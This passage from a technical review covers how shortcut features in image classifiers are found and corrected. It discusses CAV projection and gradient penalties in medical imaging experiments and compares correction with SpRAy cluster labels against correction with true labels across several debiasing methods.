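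One ImageNet example shows how a CAV can combine two features. The pictures of stoles with rounded corners all showed the same person wearing the same blue stole, so the cluster contained no examples that could separate the corners from the stole. Projection at layer 4 removed relevance from the corners, but projection at layer 10 mainly removed relevance from the stole and increased it on the corners.

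### Skin lesions and shirt collars

The skin-lesion experiment used ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs in which coloured bandages occur only beside harmless moles. A VGG16 network reached 82.15% accuracy on test images. Adding the CAV for bandages at layer 10 lowered the network's average probability for the true class from 0.97 to 0.11, and projection largely reversed the drop. These probabilities come from the training images, which partly explains why they are so high.

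Anders and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of real mole pictures with bandages. After projection at layer 10, relevance decreased on the bandages and increased on the moles. At layer 4, the CAV responded to some moles as well as to bandages, and projection sometimes reduced the relevance of both. The three example pictures show that the correction can work as intended, but they are too few to show how often it does.

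The face experiment is the most informative because it shows how many real predictions changed. A network trained on the Adience dataset to classify faces as male or female reached 94.02% accuracy, partly by using shirt collars as a cue for men. Women with visible collars were rare in the data, so the researchers estimated the CAV from pictures of men only.

In pictures of men, projection at layer 10 reduced relevance on collars but also on uncovered ears, which often appear with them. In pictures of women, it sometimes treated long hair or a pearl necklace as a collar, and it did not reliably reduce relevance on real collars.

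| True class | Errors that projection corrected | Correct predictions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The percentages make projection look better than it was, because the network had made far more correct predictions than errors. If it was 94% accurate for both groups, projection would correct about 5 errors and cause about 4 in 1,000 pictures of men. In 1,000 pictures of women, it would correct about 2 and cause about 8. Anders and colleagues report that accuracy fell overall. This might be acceptable for a fairer classifier, but the women's results suggest that the correction was inaccurate for the group it was meant to help.

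### Semi-automated annotation in Reveal2Revise

Reveal2Revise joins these steps into a cycle: find a shortcut, estimate its direction, correct the network and test it again. Pahde and colleagues added tools for annotating images and tested the procedure on four medical datasets. In each dataset, they added an artificial shortcut to some samples of one class and also looked for existing shortcuts.

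| Dataset | Task | Samples | Inserted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Type of skin lesion | 25,331 | Black microscope circle on 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir | Disease in images of the digestive tract | 10,662 | Timestamp on 10% of images with disease |
| CheXpert (subset) | Enlarged heart in chest X-rays | 28,878 | Extra brightness in 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart |
| PTB-XL | Heart conditions in electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 21,837 | Constant signal in the first second of one lead, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

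No single search method found every shortcut easily. For melanomas, clustering pixel maps revealed the microscope circles, but pictures with rulers were scattered across the plot. Those pictures formed a cluster when the researchers used relevance from an inner layer. In the ECGs, half of the affected class had the artificial signal, so these recordings did not stand out as unusual. Prototypes of concept relevance made them visible, with one prototype covering 50% of the test recordings.

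A cluster usually contains only some of the images with a shortcut. To find the rest, Pahde and colleagues compute a CAV from the cluster and score every image by

s = vᵀa(x),

which is high when the activations point along the CAV. A person checks the highest-scoring images that don't yet have a shortcut label and corrects the labels. The method then estimates a better CAV from the new labels, and the cycle repeats until the labels no longer change.

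The researchers measured the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every image with the shortcut ranks above every image without it. For pacemakers in X-rays, which occur more often in patients with an enlarged heart, average precision depended strongly on the layer. In VGG16, it was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 at the tenth. For bandages, the CAV's average precision was at least 0.98 at all four layers they tested, while the best single unit at each layer reached only 0.29 to 0.44. But in the last block of ResNet50, another standard image network, a single unit ranked pacemakers better than the CAV did, with an average precision of 0.95 compared with 0.77.

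Some of the highest-scoring images without a label contained a ruler or pacemaker that earlier annotators had missed, so the true rankings may be slightly better than these figures indicate.

The researchers located the shortcut within an image by explaining the score s instead of the class score. They multiplied each activation by the matching entry of the CAV and passed the results back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced a heatmap. An automatic threshold turned the heatmap into a mask. They compared these masks with the true ones by intersection over union, the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. The best result was 0.68 for timestamps but only 0.16 for microscope circles, because the heatmaps marked only the border of the circle.

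An incomplete mask can still be useful. With VGG16 on the skin lesions, the pixel penalty worked as well with the automatic masks as with the true ones, probably because the network relied on the border and a mask of the border was enough.

### Correcting the medical classifiers

Pahde and colleagues tested each corrected network on images without the inserted shortcut and again with the shortcut in every image. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy in both tests.

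| Method | Skin, without / with shortcut | Digestive tract, without / with | X-rays, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| Pixel penalty, automatic masks | 87% / 43% | 97% / 76% | not tested |
| Pixel penalty, true masks | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | not tested |
| Gradient penalty along the CAV | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| Projection | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
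| Reactive projection | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

The gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut in all three datasets, and lowered accuracy on images without it by at most one point. Projection also improved accuracy on images with the shortcut but reduced it on clean images, by 14 points on the digestive tract dataset. Applying projection reactively avoided almost all of this loss. For VGG16 on skin lesions, projection lowered accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%.

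The best method also depended on the type of network. For VGG16 on skin lesions, the pixel penalty with true masks reached 73% on images with the shortcut, compared with 64% for the gradient penalty. On the ECGs, where the uncorrected network wrongly diagnosed a thickened left ventricle in 43% of cases when the artificial signal was present, projection reduced this to 2%, the gradient penalty to 9% and the pixel penalty to 32%. (The pixel penalty here applied to points in time.)

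Corrections based on a CAV hardly helped the vision transformers. With the microscope circle in every image, accuracy rose from 27% to at most 31%, and with the timestamp it stayed within one point of the original 42%. The pixel penalty raised accuracy to 59% with the circle and 54% with the timestamp. After the gradient penalty, the measured sensitivity along the CAV was zero to two decimal places, but the networks still made nearly as many mistakes with the shortcut present. They must have reacted to it in ways this measure missed, such as along other directions or through changes too large for a gradient to describe.

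Low relevance on the shortcut did not reliably indicate high accuracy either. In ResNet50, projection reduced the timestamp's share of relevance from 51% to 18%, while the gradient penalty reduced it only to 34%. But the gradient penalty gave higher accuracy on images with timestamps, 96% compared with 92% for projection. A developer should therefore test a corrected network on images with the shortcut instead of relying on its heatmaps or its sensitivity to the CAV.

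These tests used inserted shortcuts, whose exact form the researchers knew. Natural shortcuts such as rulers and pacemakers vary more, and nobody can easily add a realistic pacemaker to every X-ray. The penalties also require careful tuning, since the best λ for the gradient penalty ranged from 10 to 5 × 10¹², depending on the dataset and network.

### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

The image networks in the medical experiments all started from weights trained on ImageNet, and a developer who reuses a pretrained network may also inherit its shortcuts. Anders and colleagues warn that representations learned from flawed data tend to have the same flaws. For example, a pretrained network could carry a feature for the Latin-letter watermark into a task whose own data has no watermarks.

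CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with text, could develop a dependence on logos in this way. A company's logo in a photograph helps predict a caption that names the company or its product, so learning to represent the logo helps the network match the two. A classifier built on CLIP's features could then respond to logos even if none of the pictures its developer used contained one.

Deep feature reweighting and other methods that retrain only the last layer can fail when the developer's data doesn't contain the shortcut. Suppose one unit in the pretrained network has an activation of 2 for a horse and 3 for a certain logo. The developer fits a last layer on pictures of horses and cars without the logo, and the unit gets a positive weight for "horse" because it separates the two classes. A car with the logo then receives more evidence for "horse" from this unit than a horse does.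 Balancing the developer's groups would not help, because none of them contains the logo, and validation accuracy could be perfect on every group.

The developer can look for such a shortcut by tracing explanations back through the pretrained layers to the pixels, if the available images contain it, or by pasting suspected logos into pictures of every class. If a logo changes the predictions, the developer can refit the last layer on these edited pictures. This works if another unit responds to the logo but not to horses, because the new layer can subtract that unit's activation. If the only unit that responds to the logo also responds to horses, refitting can't separate the two, and the developer has to correct an earlier layer where they are still separate or retrain more of the network.

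## How well correction works when the labels come from clusters

Most of these corrections need shortcut labels, and researchers usually test them with labels they already have. A developer who has found a shortcut by clustering explanations has to get the labels from the clusters. Delzer and Bender measured how much this matters by correcting the same biased networks once with true shortcut labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

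### Nine biased networks

They used the five datasets on which Bender and colleagues had tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), and resampled four of them into two versions of 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the bird example. In the asymmetric version, half of the images in one class have the shortcut, but only 10 of 500 in the other do, so there is only one minority group. The fifth dataset, the follicles, was too small to resample, so they used its 1,507 images as they were. Its smallest group makes up 7.8% of the images.

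Some of the shortcuts are continuous. In the smiling task, for example, every face has a watermark with an opacity anywhere from 0 to 1, but the shortcut label records only whether the opacity is above 0.5.

For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, from random starting weights. They kept the version with the highest ordinary accuracy on the validation images, as would a developer who did not suspect a shortcut. The test sets are much larger, with at least 400 images per group for the squares, smiling faces and tumour tissue.

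| Dataset and shortcut | Version | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | Symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| | Asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Smiling, watermark opacity | Symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| | Asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| Hair colour, gender | Symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
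| | Asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17), colour cast | Symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| | Asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Follicles, size | Original | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

Seven of the nine networks classified every training image correctly, so they had memorised their minority images. The network with the best validation accuracy, 99.0%, was hardly better than guessing when all groups were weighted equally. The hair-colour networks were among the least biased. Delzer and Bender attribute this to gender being a complex cue, since a network has to combine features such as beards, make-up and hairstyles to recognise it.

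### How accurate the cluster labels were

To obtain labels, Delzer and Bender computed relevance scores for all training and validation images with Concept Relevance Propagation and built spectral embeddings. They varied the layer, the number of eigenvectors and the way they condensed the scores. If no setting separated the images acceptably, they used no SpRAy labels for that dataset.

The table shows the minority groups. An image counts as correct if it really belongs to the group SpRAy assigned it to.

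| Dataset | Minority group | True size | Images assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
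| Smiling, asymmetric | Smiling, bold watermark | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric | Healthy, purple cast | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| | Tumour, pink cast | 10 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | Tumour, purple cast | 10 | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Hair colour, both versions | All | 10 each | no usable labels | – |

The labels for background brightness were almost perfect, with 3 errors in 1,000 images in the symmetric version and 7 in the asymmetric one. For gender, there were no usable labels at all. (The paper's text lists the symmetric smiling dataset among those without labels, but its tables show that the asymmetric one is missing.)

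Overall label accuracy is misleading on the symmetric smiling faces, for the same reason that a classifier's overall accuracy is. SpRAy labelled 964 of 1,000 images correctly, but someone could get 980 right without looking at the watermarks, by marking every unsmiling face as having a faint watermark and every smiling face as having a bold one.

The errors also mean that a set balanced using these labels is not actually balanced. Suppose a developer draws 12 images from each of the four groups that SpRAy found among these faces. About 10 of the 12 images labelled "not smiling, bold watermark" actually have a faint one, and 5 of the 12 labelled "smiling, faint watermark" have a bold one. The watermark alone would then still predict the class of about 80% of the images, instead of the 50% expected in a balanced set.

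For the follicles, 63% of the images assigned to the smallest group (small growing follicles) belonged there, compared with 76% to 97% in the other three groups. These figures are less certain because the group sizes listed with them add up to 1,300 and don't match the dataset the paper describes.

### Why SpRAy missed the shortcuts

Delzer and Bender think the main problem was that there were too few minority images. Ten pictures of faces may differ so much in pose, lighting and background that their explanations have no common pattern. The watermark's continuous opacity probably made this worse, since watermarks with opacities of 0.45 and 0.55 get different labels but look almost the same. They had expected better results for the watermark, because the original SpRAy paper had demonstrated the method on a similar one.

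But too few images can't be the only cause. In the asymmetric tissue data, the healthy class has 250 images from each hospital, yet SpRAy's labels were only 71% correct for one group and 65% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. The colour cast is a simple feature, but Delzer and Bender note that it is often subtle.

Other features also dominated some clusters. A few slides from one hospital have a black bar across part of the image, and in the symmetric sample these slides all happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped these slides together, and the colour cast never appeared as a separate cluster in that class. In the hair-colour data, the plots often arranged the faces by background colour instead of gender.

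Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because they needed labels for the shortcuts they had chosen. For a developer without a particular shortcut in mind, the black bar could be a useful discovery, since it predicted the healthy class perfectly in these data. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the network used the bar or the background colour, and they could not measure a correction without true labels for these features. Small samples often contain coincidences like this, so an analyst may find several suspicious clusters and still miss the most harmful shortcut.

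### Manual clustering and the choice of layer

The labels in the table come from clusters that Delzer and Bender outlined by hand. They first tried k-means, DBSCAN, HDBSCAN (a variant of DBSCAN) and agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. These algorithms almost never produced usable labels, and only DBSCAN occasionally came close. So they plotted each embedding with t-SNE and UMAP and drew the cluster boundaries in ViRelAy, a program for exploring such plots.

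They suspect that the algorithms did badly because the groups differed so much in size. A simple example shows how this can happen with k-means, which minimises the total squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Suppose 490 maps lie evenly along a line of length 1, and the other ten lie together at a distance of 1 beyond one end. A person would see two clusters. Separating the ten maps gives a total of about 41, all of it from the 490. Cutting the 490 in half and adding the ten to the nearer half gives about 25, so k-means chooses the wrong division. DBSCAN doesn't minimise this total, which may be why it did better.

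UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but tended to break the majority into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. In t-SNE plots, the images often formed a smooth sequence from dark to bright backgrounds without a clear boundary. Delzer and Bender found that comparing several plots with different settings was most reliable.

The choice of layer for the relevance scores mattered most. For the squares, layer 6 separated dark and bright backgrounds well, while layer 12, just before the final classification, split the majority into fragments. For the follicles, smiling faces and tissue, the last or second-to-last layer before the output usually worked best. This fits the idea that earlier layers represent simple features more distinctly, but finding the right layer took a lot of trial and error.

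How easily a person could interpret the heatmaps did not predict how good the clusters would be. On the celebrity photographs, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often led to useless clusters, while unclear heatmaps of the squares led to very good ones. Clustering only needs explanations to be similar within a group and different between groups.

The researchers knew which shortcut each dataset contained and could recognise the right plot when they saw it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have arrived at the same labels, so their successes are less convincing as evidence that an analyst could discover an unknown shortcut this way. Their failures are more convincing, because two people who knew they were looking for gender could not find it in any of the plots, and an analyst who didn't know would be unlikely to do better.

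### Correction with true labels and with cluster labels

Delzer and Bender tested deep feature reweighting (DFR), group DRO, projection along a concept activation vector (CAV), the gradient penalty along a CAV, and CFKD. CFKD uses no shortcut labels, so it has only one result per dataset. The first table gives average group accuracy for the five datasets with SpRAy labels. In cells with two figures, the first is the result with true labels and the second is the result with SpRAy labels.

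| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
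| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

The second table gives worst-group accuracy in the same form.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Gradient penalty | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 / 5.0 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 | 78.0 |
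| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 / 18.8 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 | 51.2 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 / 57.5 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 | 66.7 |

Compared with no correction, correction with SpRAy labels raised the average score in 19 of the 20 cases and the worst-group score in 16. True labels gave a higher average than SpRAy labels in 14 cases, a lower one in 5, and the same one in 1.

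On the squares, the SpRAy labels were almost identical to the true ones, so the differences in accuracy there are due to chance. On the asymmetric version, projection scored 85.2% with true labels and 76.2% with SpRAy labels, and its worst-group accuracy differed by 31 points. A difference of a few points on the other datasets is therefore weak evidence about label quality. The largest losses were in the gradient penalty's averages, which fell by 11.7 points on the smiling faces and 11.0 on the follicles, only slightly more than the 9-point chance difference on the squares.

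These comparisons leave out the four datasets without usable SpRAy labels, where a developer would have had nothing to correct with. If those four count as no improvement, the average gains over all nine datasets are as follows.

| Method | Gain with true labels | Gain with SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Group DRO | 6.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Projection | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
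| Gradient penalty | 14.3 points | 6.7 points |
| CFKD (no labels) | 19.4 points | – |

By this measure, the label-based methods lost about 45% to 75% of their benefit when they relied on SpRAy. Most of the loss came from datasets with no labels, except for DFR, which lost more from poorer results on the labelled datasets. On hair colour, even with true labels, the label-based methods raised the average by at most 2.4 points on either version, while CFKD raised it by 6.4 and 11.0.

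Projection improved the average on all five datasets even with poor labels, which surprised Delzer and Bender. This may be because projection rescales the difference between the two groups' average activations to length 1, so only its direction matters. Among the unsmiling faces, 20% of those that SpRAy labelled "bold" really had a bold watermark, compared with about 1% of those it labelled "faint". These errors shrink the difference to about a fifth of its correct length, but they don't change its direction if the wrongly labelled faces are otherwise typical.

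### The tumour tissue that CFKD did not correct

CFKD worked well on the symmetric tissue data. On the asymmetric version, it left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, so some other group must have improved.

Delzer and Bender examined the generated images but could not find the reason. The images looked realistic. As the method intends, the cells had changed in some images and mainly the colour in others. The changes were concentrated between the cells and did not resemble adversarial noise. Judging whether an edited slide still shows a tumour takes a pathologist's knowledge, so a developer without that knowledge could hardly tell a good counterfactual from a bad one. The image generator is also slow and has many settings, which made a systematic search for better settings impractical.

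With SpRAy labels on the same data, Group DRO, projection and the gradient penalty all raised the average score slightly but lowered the worst group's score, in projection's case from 42.1% to 32.2%. Only DFR raised both. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that the other three methods made the classifier less reliable for the patients it already served worst.

### Choosing a model with two minority images

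Except on the follicles, each minority group has two validation images. Average group accuracy weights the four groups equally, so one of these images changes it by 12.5 points, while an image from a group of 98 changes it by about a quarter of a point. On the symmetric tissue data, for example, the uncorrected network classified both validation images of one minority group correctly and both of the other incorrectly. Its average group accuracy was 75.0% in validation but 55.3% in testing.

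The problem grows with the number of settings a developer tries. For projection, Delzer and Bender compared 13 positions in the network, two classes and two kinds of CAV, which already makes 52 combinations. A network that gets half of all minority images right has a 6% chance of correctly classifying all four minority images in the validation set. If 52 such networks made their errors independently, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got all four right. Real networks make similar errors to one another, so the true figure is lower, but the highest score can easily be due to luck.

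Validation did not always select the setting that did best on the test set. When projection corrected the asymmetric hair-colour network, validation selected layer 1, although layer 6 gave the best test result. On the follicles, validation with true labels selected a CAV from a support vector machine, which averaged 76.6% on the test set. Using the pattern estimate instead, with all other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%. This is probably why projection appeared to do better with SpRAy labels than with true labels on the follicles.

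Mislabelled validation images make choosing a model by its validation score even less reliable. Delzer and Bender found that, on the smiling faces with SpRAy labels, the 20 gradient-penalty models with the highest validation scores varied widely in their test results. The model ranked first reached 57.0%, while the one ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. The poor labels had therefore not prevented a good correction, but the validation scores could not be used to identify it. On the follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing by validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

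DFR and group DRO have few settings to tune, so their results are less likely to be due to luck. The gradient penalty has many settings, and Delzer and Bender found that small changes to them could alter its results drastically and that good settings for one dataset did not work on another. They question whether others could reproduce its results.

Collecting more validation images is expensive when a group is rare. Estimating a group's accuracy to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 images of that group, so a developer would need to collect about 10,000 images if the group makes up 1% of the data. CFKD avoids this by selecting models by feedback accuracy, but the reliability of that measure depends on the teacher and the image generator.

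### How fair the comparison was

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally outperform DFR and group DRO, and that CFKD is the most consistent. CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. Bender helped develop CFKD, and the comparison gave it some advantages.

Most importantly, CFKD's teacher was again an oracle trained on unbiased data, so CFKD could draw on information from images that the other methods never saw. Some of its gains may have little to do with the shortcut, because CFKD still improved the classifier when Bender and colleagues tested it on data with no correlation between shortcut and class. They suggest that the teacher had passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. However, the gradient penalty improved the classifier by a similar amount in that setting after extensive tuning, so the teacher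 may not fully explain the gain.

Adding generated images can also help without a teacher. As a control, Bender and colleagues added images altered by the same kind of generator, but without regard to the classifier's errors. This raised the average on the smiling faces from 51.3% to 63.1%, about two fifths of CFKD's gain there. It added only 3.8 points on the squares and nothing on hair colour, tissue or follicles, so most of CFKD's benefit depended on choosing and labelling the right images.

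CFKD generated four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Someone who already knew the shortcut could label the original images instead, which would take only 1,000 judgements. CFKD's practical advantage is therefore greatest when the shortcut is unknown.

DFR had to be run without the held-out images that its developers recommend. Delzer and Bender instead used 32 training images, eight from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there were almost no errors to learn from. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and DFR raised the average by 10 points.

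The shortage of new minority images is a more likely reason for DFR's failure on the squares than its inability to change earlier layers. Delzer and Bender also suggest the second reason, because simple features are easier to separate in those layers. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer of the same network and reached 94.5% on the symmetric squares, compared with 52.1% for DFR, so the network's features were good enough.

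Group DRO had a similar disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already memorised their training images instead of using it to train new ones. The study shows that both methods do poorly under these conditions, but not that explanation-based methods are better in general.

The study also does not independently confirm the earlier CFKD paper, because most of its figures for the symmetric datasets and the follicles are the same as those published in 2025. The main exception is DFR, which scores 63.2% on the symmetric tissue data, compared with 71.9% in the earlier paper, and 82.7% on the follicles, compared with 73.3%. Differences this large between two papers with a shared research team are another reason not to give much weight to the exact ranking of the methods.

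CFKD's lead on the symmetric squares and the smiling faces is too large for these objections to overturn, provided a reliable teacher is available. The findings about labels and validation are more secure, since the researchers' prior knowledge should have improved the labels and the problem with two validation images follows from simple arithmetic. All the results come from one small network architecture, two-class tasks and a single known shortcut at a time.

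### Other results with discovered labels

Clustered explanations worked better in Chakraborty and colleagues' ExMap, where automatic clustering gave a worst-group accuracy on CelebA within 2.5 points of what true labels achieved. However, ExMap's smallest CelebA group had 182 validation images, whereas Delzer and Bender had ten images for training and validation together. Clustering may therefore work well enough with hundreds of minority images but fail with a handful, though the two studies also used different networks and explanation methods.

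Since 2025, two other groups have measured how well their own methods correct shortcuts using clusters of activations or image features. Kuhn and colleagues' largest gain came on the knee X-rays, but the letters in those images are either present or absent, which makes them an easier target than a watermark of varying opacity. Luo and colleagues' clusters separated men from women in CelebA almost perfectly, although SpRAy failed to separate them in Delzer and Bender's data. Luo and colleagues clustered features from the pretrained network CLIP, while Delzer and Bender's network had been trained on only 800 faces.

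The searches by Pahde and colleagues help explain why a single clustering can miss a shortcut, although the researchers did not compare corrections made with true and discovered labels. They clustered both images and a network's units, grouping the units by how similarly the network used them. For skin lesions, clustering the units revealed units that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. The added brightness in chest X-rays did not stand out among the units but was easy to find by clustering the images. A shortcut can escape notice because its exceptions are too rare, but also because it is too common to look unusual, as the timestamps and the ECG signal were.

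Their procedure also has a person check the labels, a step that Delzer and Bender's comparison omitted. For the symmetric smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 42 images to the two minority groups. A person checking the watermarks in those 42 could have removed 29 wrong labels and kept 13 of the 20 true minority images, though medium-opacity watermarks would be hard to judge by eye.
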